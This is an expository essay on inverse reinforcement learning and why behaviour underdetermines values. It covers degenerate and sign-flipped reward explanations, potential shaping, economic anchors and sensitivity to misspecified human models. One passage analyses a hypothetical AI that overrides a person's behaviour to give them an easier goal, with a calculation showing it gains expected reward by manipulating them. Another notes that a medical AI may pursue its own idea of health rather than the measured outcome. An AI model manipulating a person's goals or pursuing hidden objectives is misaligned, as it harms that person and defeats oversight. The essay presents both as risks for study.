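The planner in the proof of Theorem 1 looks contrived, and the usual remedy for contrived hypotheses is Occam's razor. Any number could follow 2, 4, 6, 8 under some rule, but we expect 10 because the rule that produces it is short. This idea is made exact by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program in a given programming language that outputs a description of an object. A million nines have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits themselves will print them. An observer who follows Occam's razor gives longer hypotheses less initial probability, typically halving it for each extra bit.

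We might expect this to eliminate the planner that ignores its input, because such a planner has to contain the person's entire policy, and a human policy is enormous. But every other compatible pair contains the policy too, because running p on R produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann use this fact to construct three *degenerate* pairs, which explain the behaviour perfectly and are useless as accounts of what the person wants:

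- The *indifferent pair* consists of the planner that always returns π and a reward function that is zero everywhere. Nora wants nothing and merely follows her routine.
- The *greedy pair* consists of the planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward and a reward function that gives 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. Nora is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to do what she does.
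- The *anti-greedy pair* is the greedy pair with both signs flipped. The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 for whatever π does. Nora always does what she likes least.

All of these produce exactly the behaviour that Nora's friends attribute to nerves. The table shows how they differ in what an assistant would do if it maximised the inferred reward function. The last column gives the weekly loss if her friends are right.

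| Pair | Reward, manager absent (speak / silent) | Reward, manager present (speak / silent) | How the planner chooses | What the assistant posts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends' pair | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | best action if absent, silence if present | both comments | 0 |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | always Nora's policy | anything | 0 to 2 |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | highest reward | only when he is absent | 1 |
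| Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | lowest reward | only when he is present | 1 |
| Friends' pair with signs flipped | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | worst action if absent, silence if present | nothing | 2 |

In an example this small, the greedy pair is the colleague's view that Nora is prudent, which is not absurd. But applied to a person's whole life, the greedy pair implies that every wrong turn and every forgotten key was exactly what that person wanted.

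To see why the degenerate pairs are short, suppose that the shortest compatible pair for some person takes a billion bits. A program that outputs this pair needs only a few more bits to run the planner on the reward function and output the policy instead. A planner that ignores its input and returns this policy adds a few more, and a reward function of zero adds almost none, so the indifferent pair takes a billion bits plus a small constant. The greedy pair needs a loop that looks for the highest reward, and a reward function that checks whether an action is the one in the policy. The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with two minus signs added.

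Armstrong and Mindermann make "a few more bits" exact with a definition. They list six basic operations, including applying a planner to a reward function, turning a policy into the greedy pair's reward function, and flipping the signs of a pair. They call a programming language *c-reasonable* if using these operations to convert any pair into its degenerate or sign-flipped counterparts never adds more than c bits to the shortest description. In such a language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair. This comparison is informative only for long policies. Nora's two-line policy is so short that c would be much larger than the policy's own description.

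In a 2020 talk, Armstrong went further and said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "people are fully rational". The proof does not establish this. A pair within c bits of the shortest one can still be 2ᶜ times less probable, which is a factor of about a million for c = 20. The same NIPS reviewer complained that the constant in the submitted version could be large and asked for an upper limit. The published paper gives no limit and requires only that c be a number that we feel is low enough. For Occam's razor to favour a degenerate pair over the true one, the true one must be longer by more than c bits.

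### The same person with the opposite values

The sign flip works on any pair of planner and reward function, including the one Nora's friends believe in. For a planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p treats its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the flipped pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R). In the flipped version of her friends' account, Nora dislikes speaking up, speaks up anyway when the manager is absent, and falls silent when he is present.

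Flipping the signs adds at most c bits. It also saves at most c bits, because a second flip restores the original. A loop that looks for the smallest number is as short as one that looks for the largest. Simplicity therefore cannot reliably separate a person's reward function from its exact opposite. This holds however complex the true pair is, and it applies to the worst error in the table, in which the assistant silences Nora everywhere.

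The same trick works on any theory, but it does no harm when the theory is used only for prediction. If we reverse the sign of every force, and also reverse the law by which bodies respond to forces, the planets move as before, and nobody concludes that Occam's razor has failed in physics. The companion post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes this point with an invented theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity prescribes. No data can separate the two theories, but both are equally good for predictions. An assistant that serves Nora, however, discards the planner and maximises the reward function, so if it has inferred a reward function with the wrong sign, it will pursue the opposite of what she wants.

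*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts two reasons for attributing preferences to people. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the first: we often treat people as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict them, and we can judge the attribution by how accurate the predictions are. If we instead attribute preferences in order to satisfy them, accurate predictions are not enough.

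A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives less artificial examples. Someone who drinks coffee every morning might prefer not to, and do so only because they cannot wake up otherwise, which would make the habit a mistake. But people who have never tried heroin would probably behave as if they wanted it once they had tried it, so an AI could equally infer that they want heroin now and are mistaken to abstain. Both accounts can fit everything people do.

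The choice of pair also determines whether someone has been manipulated. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an AI that can override a person's behaviour and make them pursue a goal it chooses. On one reading, the person's values are unchanged and the new behaviour serves them badly. On another, the person is still rational and has values that also cover the new situation. An AI that gives the second reading even a small probability has a motive to override. Suppose Nora can score at most 60 out of 100 by her own values. The AI could instead give her a goal that is easy to satisfy completely, which would leave her at 59 by her old values. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that she would truly value the new goal, it expects 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 59 = 61.05 from overriding her and 60 from leaving her alone.

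### A conjecture about reasonable pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair *reasonable* if it agrees with human judgements about when people are being rational. They do not define this formally, because a formal definition would probably solve the problem. They conjecture that reasonable pairs are much longer than the shortest compatible ones, and give three reasons.

Human irrationality is intricate. In an experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. To include this bias in a planner, we would have to specify how strong it is for a given person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair also implies how far the person falls short of their best in every possible state. For the degenerate pairs, this shortfall is the same everywhere, at zero for the indifferent and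 greedy pairs and 1 at every step for the anti-greedy pair.

Reasonable pairs are long, but so is a human policy, so length alone doesn't show that a reasonable pair contains information the policy lacks. The paper's evidence that it does is that people disagree about what is rational. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a study of the Allais paradox, people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. People's judgements of their own values can also shift with the order of the questions. A reasonable pair therefore contains information about whoever judged it reasonable. If n pairs all seem reasonable for the same policy, singling out one of them takes about log₂ n bits, so resolving a thousand independent yes-or-no disagreements would take a thousand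 bits.

This is the best of the three reasons, but it assumes that the shortest program for the policy doesn't already contain the extra bits. The shortest way to reproduce a person's behaviour may be to run one particular planner on one particular reward function, and that pair may be the reasonable one. Its program would then be no longer than the policy's, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, because they are built from the policy. The proofs don't exclude this. The conjecture therefore depends on what produces human behaviour. If the brain kept its goals separate from its search for actions, as a chess program does, a short program might well separate wants from mistakes where we do. If the shortest program has dozens of interacting parts, we would still have to decide which of them count as wants.

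The remaining reason is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without success. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an indication, not a proof. The indication is weak, because nobody has found the shortest program for human behaviour either.

The submitted version stated the claim as a formal assumption. One NIPS reviewer considered it strong and unjustified, but found it convincing after reading the authors' reply. Another reviewer objected that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people.

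### Ways around the result

Complexity depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the string "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair takes millions of bits. Such a language is not c-reasonable for any small c, since converting "0" into the indifferent pair would add millions of bits. There is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language, so this objection prevents an unconditional theorem. But it doesn't help us find values, because we would need to know the true pair to design the language.

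A subtler objection is that the greedy pair wastes computation. To choose among 1,000 actions, the greedy planner has to compute the reward of each, which means running the whole policy 1,000 times. The indifferent pair runs it only once. We could therefore count running time as well as length. If the measure adds the logarithm of the running time, a thousandfold slowdown adds only about 10 bits. If it adds the running time itself, the penalty is far larger, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a planner that avoids it. This planner reads the source code of the reward function, and if it finds a policy in a thin wrapper, it runs the policy once and returns the result.

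Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because the greedy pair has a very simple planner and the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them. For Nora, we could use the greedy pair when the manager is absent and the indifferent pair when he is present. Speaking is then worth 1 when he is absent, and everything else is worth 0. This mixture differs from her friends' account only in the value of speaking in front of the manager, which determines whether an assistant would help her speak there.

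One objection is that nobody believes in these planners. After Armstrong's talk, the researcher Daniel Filan argued that a preference is more than something in one's head that affects one's decisions, since we are usually more inclined to choose what we prefer. Armstrong agreed that a richer notion of preference is necessary. Filan's condition excludes the anti-greedy planner, and also the indifferent one if a preference must always make a difference to choices. It does not exclude the greedy planner, which always chooses the action with the highest reward, because the strange part of the greedy pair is the reward function.

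We could also assume that people are nearly rational. On its own, this assumption favours the greedy pair, which involves no mistakes. To prefer her friends' account, we must also assume that a person's wants don't usually change with who is in the room. Which account is more plausible then depends on how we weigh the one mistake in her friends' account against the varying wants in the colleague's. We can't learn those weights from Nora's behaviour, which is the same under both accounts.

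A prior that favours near-rational planners is therefore a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann don't regard this as a reason to avoid such priors. They think noisy rationality is too strong an assumption, because it ignores systematic bias, and simplicity is too weak, so researchers should look for something in between. They call an early attempt by Rohin Shah and colleagues promising. Shah's group trained a planner that starts out noisily rational and then adapts to a systematically irrational person.

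The last option is to examine the person's thinking as well as their behaviour. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has three kings and two tens, which only four tens can beat. Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls, so they show their cards and the better hand wins the money. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her call is consistent with both explanations, even though their reward functions are exact opposites. If we could read Alice's thought process as a program, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

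This uses more evidence than the theorems allow, so it does not refute them. It also works only if we know what the parts of the program stand for. Armstrong illustrates this with a diagram of an agent in which knowledge and preferences combine to produce actions. If we erase the labels, we can swap knowledge and preferences without contradicting the diagram, because both connect to the rest in the same way. He thinks knowing the structure rules out a great many possibilities, but not nearly enough.

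### Hume's gap

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of a problem raised by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only describe what is. In their comparison, behaviour corresponds to what is, and the reward function to what ought to be.

We can infer from Nora's behaviour that she wants to speak up only if we classify her silence as a mistake, even though what she wants looks like an ordinary fact about her. A mistake is a failure to meet some standard, and the record of her meetings does not contain that standard. An assistant that posts her comments then uses the inferred reward function as a guide to what should happen.

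Hume's gap is also wider, because it separates values from facts of every kind, whereas Theorem 1 concerns only facts about behaviour. Someone who thinks that wants are brain states can accept Theorem 1 and still expect neuroscientists to discover what Nora wants. They would have to explain which brain states are wants and which are habits or fears, and it is not clear that brain scans alone could provide that explanation.

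People often agree about what someone wants and when someone has made a mistake. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn by observation. These assumptions are easy to overlook because they are so widely shared. In an example from Armstrong, a programmer sees their clickbait filter remove an article that is obviously not clickbait, and corrects it. The programmer thinks of this as fixing a bug, but the correction puts the programmer's own values into the filter, and it works because other people's values are similar. Armstrong concludes that a system needs at least some examples that a person has already judged, because it will not learn to make such judgements from observation alone.

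## Proofs of what can be recovered once a rationality model is assumed

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems allow for any planner, whereas an IRL algorithm usually assumes a single rationality model. If that model is exactly right, behaviour does reveal something about values. How much it reveals depends on the model, and people who sometimes choose the worse option reveal more than people who never do.

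### Optimal choice

Marek's flat is either tidy or messy. Each evening he cleans or relaxes, and the flat is tidy the next evening if he cleaned and messy if he relaxed. An evening in a tidy flat is worth x to him and an evening in a messy one is worth 0. Cleaning lowers the value of the evening by c. With γ = 0.9, having a tidy flat tomorrow is worth 0.9x today. Cleaning tonight has no effect after tomorrow, because the flat's later state depends only on what he does from tomorrow onwards. Cleaning is therefore better than relaxing by 0.9x − c, whether the flat is tidy or messy tonight.

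Suppose that x = 2 and c = 1. Then 0.9x − c = 0.8, so Marek cleans every evening if he chooses optimally. An observer who assumes optimal choice learns only that 0.9x is at least c. That also holds if x = 200 and c = 1, or if x = 0 and c = −1, which would describe someone who doesn't mind mess and likes cleaning. It even holds if x and c are both 0, because any choice is optimal for someone who values nothing.

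Ng and Russell worked out the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal when rewards depend only on the state. For Marek, that restriction means c = 0, and his cleaning then shows only that he doesn't prefer mess. Skalse and Abate (2024) expect this kind of ambiguity to be irreducible in general, so they try to describe it exactly in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

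### What noisy choice adds

Now suppose Marek is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. He cleans on 69% of evenings, because the odds are exp(0.8), or about 2.2 to one. An observer who knows β can work out from this share that 0.9x − c is exactly 0.8. Because Marek sometimes lapses, the observer gets an equation instead of an inequality, but it still has two unknowns, x and c.

The same happens in any task. As Rawat and Rust explain, choices reveal the differences between the Q-values in a state but not their overall level. An observer can therefore choose any number V(s) as the value of being in each state s. Together with the known differences, this determines every Q-value, and the reward is what remains after subtracting the value of the future:

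R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected V of the next state)

Every choice of V gives a reward function that produces exactly the observed policy, so the data leave one number per state undetermined. Marek's task has four rewards (two actions in each of two states), but his policy has only two independent probabilities.

If two observers choose different levels, and Φ(s) is the difference between them in state s, their reward functions differ by γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). This change is called *potential shaping*. Taking Φ = 2 for the tidy flat and Φ = 0 for the messy one gives a reward function that implies a different personality:

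| Flat tonight | Action | Reward if Marek wants a tidy flat | Shaping term | Reward if Marek enjoys cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tidy | clean | 1 | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 | 0.8 |
| tidy | relax | 2 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |
| messy | clean | −1 | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 0.8 |
| messy | relax | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

In the last column, Marek is indifferent to mess and enjoys cleaning. He still cleans on 69% of evenings, and the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. When we add up the discounted shaping terms, the Φ of each new state cancels with the next term, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Starting from a tidy flat, every policy is worth 2 less if Marek enjoys cleaning than if he wants a tidy flat. Cleaning every evening is worth 8 instead of 10, and relaxing every evening is worth 0 instead of 2.

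Rawat and Rust show that a perfect fit proves little here. Under maximum causal entropy with α = 1, setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability explains any person's behaviour exactly. For Marek this gives −0.37 for cleaning and −1.17 for relaxing, which are the values in the last column of the table minus 1.17. Such a reward function makes every state equally valuable, so the person it describes has no reason to think ahead. It resembles the greedy pair, which also assumes that people want to do whatever they do.

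Skalse and Abate let rewards depend on the next state as well, which earlier analyses did not, and this introduces another ambiguity. Suppose someone buys a raffle ticket with a one in ten chance of winning. They may value winning at 10 and losing at 0, or value taking part at 1 whether they win or lose. Both give an expected reward of 1, and only the expected reward affects choices under the standard models. Moving reward between possible next states without changing the expected reward is called *redistribution*. Potential shaping and redistribution are the only ambiguities that remain if the person follows the Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy model with a known β.

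### When the environment changes

The ambiguity is harmless as long as an assistant acts in the environment where it observed the person. Suppose instead that the landlord hires someone to keep the flat tidy, whatever Marek does. If he wants a tidy flat, relaxing is now worth 1 more than cleaning, and he will clean on only 27% of evenings. If he enjoys cleaning, he will still clean on 69% of them. If he wants a tidy flat but an assistant that plans his evenings has inferred that he enjoys cleaning, it will have him clean a flat that would have been tidy anyway. By his own values this plan is worth 10, while relaxing every evening would have been worth 20.

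The raffle buyer presents the same problem. If the chance of winning rises to one in two, the ticket is worth 5 to someone who values winning but still 1 to someone who values taking part.

Engineers meet this problem when they transfer learned rewards between machines. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a four-legged "ant" robot. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains a program to distinguish expert behaviour from the robot's, and rewards the robot when the program classifies its behaviour as the expert's. The learned reward depends partly on how the robot's body moved during training, and the ant failed completely with this reward when the researchers disabled two of its legs. Fu and colleagues' method learns a separate potential alongside the reward, which can absorb the part that depends on the body. With the reward from this method, the disabled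 ant developed a new crawling gait. Their proof that the method recovers the true reward (up to a constant) requires an environment without chance events and rewards that depend only on the state. Marek's cost of cleaning depends on his action, so the proof does not cover even this small example.

Some predictions are the same despite the ambiguity. Suppose that the landlord fines Marek 0.5, measured in units of reward, for every messy evening. If he wants a tidy flat, cleaning is now better by 0.9 × 2.5 − 1 = 1.25. If he enjoys cleaning, it is better by 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.25. Both reward functions predict that he will clean on 78% of evenings. The predictions match because the fine changes only the rewards, and potential shaping preserves behaviour for any reward function as long as the transition probabilities stay the same. Rawat and Rust cite economic work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues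 (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) establishing that important classes of predictions can still be identified when the reward function is only partly identified. But an observer has to check that a question belongs to one of these classes before relying on the answer.

### Watching the same person in another environment

The observer can also learn more by watching the person in a changed environment. Suppose Marek gets a dog that undoes his cleaning half the time. Cleaning is now better than relaxing by 0.45x − c, and he does it on 47.5% of evenings, so 0.45x − c = −0.1. Subtracting this from 0.9x − c = 0.8 leaves 0.45x = 0.9, so x = 2 and c = 1. The observer can now tell that Marek wants a tidy flat and dislikes cleaning.

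According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities are enough to identify rewards up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues (2022) showed that observations from suitably varied environments can guarantee correct predictions in a new one even if they don't fully identify the reward. Different planning horizons also help identify rewards. On his last evening in the flat, Marek has no future tidiness to gain, so his choice depends only on c. Yao and colleagues (2024) proved that observing experts with different horizons identifies both their rewards and their discount factors.

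We can also restrict the reward function. If Marek's rewards could depend only on the state, c would be 0 and x would be 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89, which is a single answer but the wrong one. The restriction doesn't always yield a single answer, either. According to Rawat and Rust's summary, Kim and colleagues (2021) proved that full identification under the maximum entropy model requires, among other things, that the task be *aperiodic*, meaning that returns to a state aren't limited to fixed intervals. For example, if a nurse strictly alternates between day and night shifts, we could add 5 to the reward of every day shift without changing any choice the nurse makes.

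The solution for Marek assumes that he values the same things and is equally reliable before and after getting the dog. If he cared less about tidiness once he had a pet, the two equations would contain different values of x and the answer would be wrong. Some economists and philosophers dispute this assumption because they doubt that preferences stay fixed across contexts.

### The same problem in economics

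Economists had reached the same conclusion before Ng and Russell published the first IRL algorithms. In *dynamic discrete choice*, the branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of choices, Hotz and Miller (1993) and Rust (1994) showed that choices do not uniquely determine the reward function. Researchers in this field usually resolve this by assuming they already know the reward of one action, the *anchor action*, in every state. This gives them the one number per state that choices do not determine, so they can work out the level of the Q-values and then all the other rewards.

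The natural anchor for Marek is relaxing, and the convenient value is 0. If the economist sets relaxing to 0 in both a tidy flat and a messy one, then x = 0 and c = −0.8, and they conclude that Marek enjoys cleaning. The correct values are 2 in the tidy flat and 0 in the messy one, but to set them the economist would have to know how much Marek values tidiness, which is what they wanted to find out. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model still fits the observed choices perfectly, but its predictions for new situations may be wrong.

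Some anchors are more plausible. Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people who read fiction in instalments, to separate the enjoyment of a chapter from the anticipation of later ones. They assumed that quitting the series yields a reward of 0, with no rewards afterwards, and used the estimated preferences to test pricing policies, such as making weaker episodes free. This anchor still implies that quitting after a cliffhanger feels the same as quitting after a dull chapter.

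Economists also try to identify the discount factor and the person's beliefs, so they face more ambiguity than most IRL researchers. Marek, for example, might relax because he wrongly thinks that the flat stays tidy by itself. The standard solution is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true transition probabilities. When the rewards are known, researchers can sometimes infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that a server wants only to win the game and estimated how the players think their choice of serve affects their chances.

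### People who are still learning what they like

The results so far assume that the person's policy stays fixed while the observer watches, but people are often still discovering their preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a recommendation system whose user is still trying out film genres. The user finds out how much they enjoy each film, but the system observes only what they watch.

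One model of such a user assumes *no regret*, meaning that the user's average loss per film, compared with always watching their favourite genre, shrinks to zero over time. This assumption is weak, because it allows any method of learning that eventually works, but it is enough for finding the favourite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a system that always recommends the genre the user watched last will lose, in total, at most 1 more than the user lost while learning.

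But the assumption yields nothing else about the user's preferences. Suppose a user watches only thrillers from the start. The user may value thrillers at 1 and other genres at 0, or may value all genres equally. In either case the user has no regret, and the system observes the same behaviour. The two reward functions are a fixed distance apart, so any guess is at least half that distance from one of them, however many films the system observes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this example to prove that no algorithm observing a no-regret learner can guarantee that its average error shrinks.

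The outcome is better if the user applies the Boltzmann rule to estimates of their own enjoyment that become accurate over time. Suppose that, after many films, 60% were thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% dramas. The system takes the logarithms of these shares, divides by β, and shifts the results so that they average zero. With β = 1, this gives 0.83 for thrillers, 0.13 for comedies and −0.96 for dramas. The user's early experiments distort these numbers, but their influence fades as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method's total error grows roughly as the square root of the number of films if the user's own total error grows no faster than that, so the average error per film shrinks towards zero.

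The guarantee is weakest for options that people rarely choose. If the true share of dramas is 10% and the observed share is 11%, the estimated value is off by about 0.1. An error of one percentage point in the share of thrillers changes their estimated value by less than 0.02. The method also requires knowing β and the sum of the rewards. In tasks with several states, it recovers Q-values and requires their sum in each state, which is again the one number per state that choices do not determine.

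Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann model fits people's limited abilities poorly, because a perfect Boltzmann learner would have to estimate every value exactly. So the assumption that makes the other preferences recoverable is also the less realistic one.

### Raters who may prefer the worse option

So far the observer has known β. When several people judge the same things, researchers may want to estimate a different β for each person, because some are careful, some answer at random, and some consistently give the opposite of the intended answer. The consistent opposite is useful information if we know to reverse it. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, train simulated robots from such judgements. Each rater k compares pairs of robot behaviours and prefers i to j with probability

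1 / (1 + exp(−αₖ × (R(i) − R(j))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a personal rationality parameter αₖ, which Hosseini and colleagues call *trust*. It may be positive, zero or negative.

Suppose one rater prefers video A to video B 73% of the time and another does so 27% of the time. Their log-odds of preferring A are about +1 and −1. The probabilities depend only on trust multiplied by the difference in reward, so the data fit equally well if A is better by 1 and the raters' trusts are 1 and −1, or if B is better by 1 and their trusts are −1 and 1.

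Hosseini and colleagues prove that this holds in general, provided that chains of comparisons connect all the behaviours and that chains of shared comparisons between behaviours of unequal value connect all the raters with non-zero trust. The data then determine the rewards up to an added constant and a multiplier that may be negative, with the trusts divided by the same multiplier. Setting the largest absolute trust to 1 fixes the multiplier's size but leaves its sign undetermined. This gives the negated pair (−p, −R) again, here within a standard model that allows β to be negative.

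Since the data can't settle the sign, the training procedure does. Hosseini and colleagues start with all rewards at zero and equal trust in everyone. The first update then amounts to a vote, and later updates reinforce the side that won it by trusting those who agree and reversing those who don't. If the rewards instead start at large random values, the first update of trust favours whichever raters happen to agree with them. In simulations with four raters and 200 runs per setting, the share of runs that reached the correct sign was:

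| Raters | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten raters in every possible mixture, starting from zero gave the correct sign in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, but did little better than chance when the two groups were the same size. Each rater judged separate pairs, so the simulations did not meet the theorem's condition that raters share comparisons. Fitting a single reward model to everyone's answers still links the raters, but Hosseini and colleagues describe this as a feature of the training, not as a proof of identification.

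The method therefore assumes that most raters are right. This may be reasonable when a few people are careless or malicious. But if most raters shared a bias, the method would treat their ratings as correct and reverse the ratings of the minority who did not share it.

### Predicting behaviour when the rewards are visible

Even an observer who could see the rewards as well as the choices, and so faced none of these ambiguities, often couldn't predict what an agent would do in a new environment, because the agent's beliefs about the world are hidden. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. The paper is about AI systems, but the proofs assume only an agent that has a causal model of its environment, knows what its decisions do there, and makes the best decision according to that model.

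In Bellot and colleagues' example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In the training data, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a particular level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the training data exactly. In one, A works for 20% of the new patients and B for 80%. In the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%. The AI's past behaviour doesn't show which model it has learned, so the doctors can't predict which treatment it will choose.

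Their main theorem states exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after such a change. Its simplest form compares the worst case for one treatment with the best case for the other. In the training data, 40% of patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. B worked for all of them, so it must work for at least 40% of the new patients. A worked for half of them and might work for everyone else, so it could work for up to 20% + 60% = 80%. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 90% of patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates, B would work for at least 90% and A for at most 55%. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose A.

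Watching the agent in more environments narrows the possibilities, as it does with Marek. But if the agent knows that something about the environment has changed, and neither it nor the observer knows anything about how, no amount of data lets the observer rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour can never show whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have fared equally well had they belonged to another group. Observed success rates do, however, place upper and lower limits on the agent's beliefs about the harm it causes.

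The next result drops the assumption that the observer can see what the agent values. The medical AI may be pursuing its own idea of health, which differs from the recorded test result. If the observer assumes that at least 90% of good test results also count as good by the AI's standard, they can still put bounds on what it might do, though looser ones. If they assume nothing about how the test results relate to the AI's standard, they can't put any bounds on what it might do.

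## Proofs of how far a wrong rationality model misleads

An observer can work out exactly how much better Marek finds cleaning than relaxing if he chooses exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts. No real person does, so we need to know whether a model that is nearly right leads to values that are nearly right. On the refinement view, it does. If it doesn't, a model could improve for years while the inferred values stayed badly wrong.

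Two groups have studied mathematically how errors in a model of human behaviour affect the inferred values, and they reached contrasting conclusions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) argue in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that better models of people generally yield better estimates of what they want. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function.

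### Measuring the error in a model

Hong and colleagues measure how wrong a model is by its *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the person's real behaviour. In a given state s this is

Σ_a π(a | s) × ln(π(a | s) / m(a | s))

where π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a and m(a | s) is the probability that the model gives it. The divergence is zero when the model is right. If Marek cleans on 69% of evenings and a model predicts 60%, it is about 0.017, and if the model predicts 50%, it is about 0.074. It is infinite if the person ever does something that the model considers impossible, so the optimal-choice model is infinitely far from anyone who sometimes slips.

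The comparison uses the person's *true* reward function, unlike the usual check of how well a model fits the data. In the canteen, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 fits the 80% perfectly by setting the value of cake at 1.39. But suppose the customer is short-sighted and cake is really worth −1.23. With that value, the model predicts cake on only 23% of days, and the divergence between 80% and 23% is 0.74. A model can therefore fit every observation and still have a large error in this sense. We can calculate the error only if we know from some other source what the person wants.

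Hong and colleagues describe the reward function with one or more parameters θ, such as the position of a target that someone is steering towards. The observer picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under the assumed model. The error in the inferred values is the squared distance between this θ and the true one.

### A nearly perfect model and a bad inference

Hong and colleagues prove a negative result for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any record of behaviour. For every such combination, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, in every state and for every θ, but for whom the squared error of the inference is more than half of the largest possible one. To exclude bad luck, they also require each recorded action to be the most probable one for that person.

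That constant is slightly too strong. If θ runs from 0 to 1 and the observer infers 0.5, the truth is at most 0.5 away, so the squared error is at most a quarter of its largest possible value. The construction does guarantee an unsquared error of about half the largest possible distance, which is still large.

Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. The person prefers low numbers if their θ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. The observer sees a single choice close to 1, assumes Boltzmann rationality, and infers that θ is close to 1. The person does follow the Boltzmann model unless their θ is below 0.001, in which case they overrate the numbers in a tiny interval around the observed choice by a factor of a billion.

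Suppose this interval is a trillionth of the dial wide. The person then lands in it about once in 1,700 tries, and the KL divergence is only about 0.01. But the recorded setting is far more probable for a person with θ near 0 than for anyone else, so an observer with the right model would have inferred the opposite preference.

The construction is adversarial because it starts from the record and places the person's bias exactly there. The condition meant to rule out bad luck doesn't help much, because with continuous actions the most probable point can lie in an interval the person rarely hits. If this person set the dial 10,000 times, the observer would see about six strange settings among thousands of ordinary ones, which would correctly indicate a low θ. Hong and colleagues accept that such a case is unlikely in practice.

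### When small errors stay small

Their positive theorem limits the expected error:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The expectation on the left is over the records the person might produce, and the average on the right is over the states the person visits, at the true θ only.

The number c comes from a condition called *strong log-concavity*, which requires the log-probability of every action to curve downwards as θ changes, at a rate of at least c everywhere. Suppose someone's favourite room temperature is θ, and they set the thermostat to θ with a normally distributed error of one degree. The log-probability of a setting a is then a constant minus (a − θ)²/2, so c = 1. If this person habitually sets the thermostat half a degree too high and the observer doesn't know it, the divergence is 0.5²/2 = 0.125 and the theorem's bound on the squared error is 0.25. The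 observer's estimate is half a degree too high, so its squared error is exactly 0.25.

The published proof has a gap. In the last step it discards a term as if it were a KL divergence, which is never negative, but the term can be negative, and in the thermostat example it is −0.125. The bound still holds when data are unlimited, by a shorter argument:

1. With unlimited data, the observer's choice of θ is the one whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the person's behaviour.
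2. Since no divergence is below zero, the divergence at the true θ exceeds this minimum by at most its own size.
3. By strong log-concavity, moving a distance d away from the minimum raises the divergence by at least (c/2) × d².
4. So (c/2) × d² is at most the divergence at the true θ, and rearranging gives the bound.

This argument requires only the assumed model to be log-concave. This is an advantage because researchers can examine their own model but not the rule that produces a person's behaviour.

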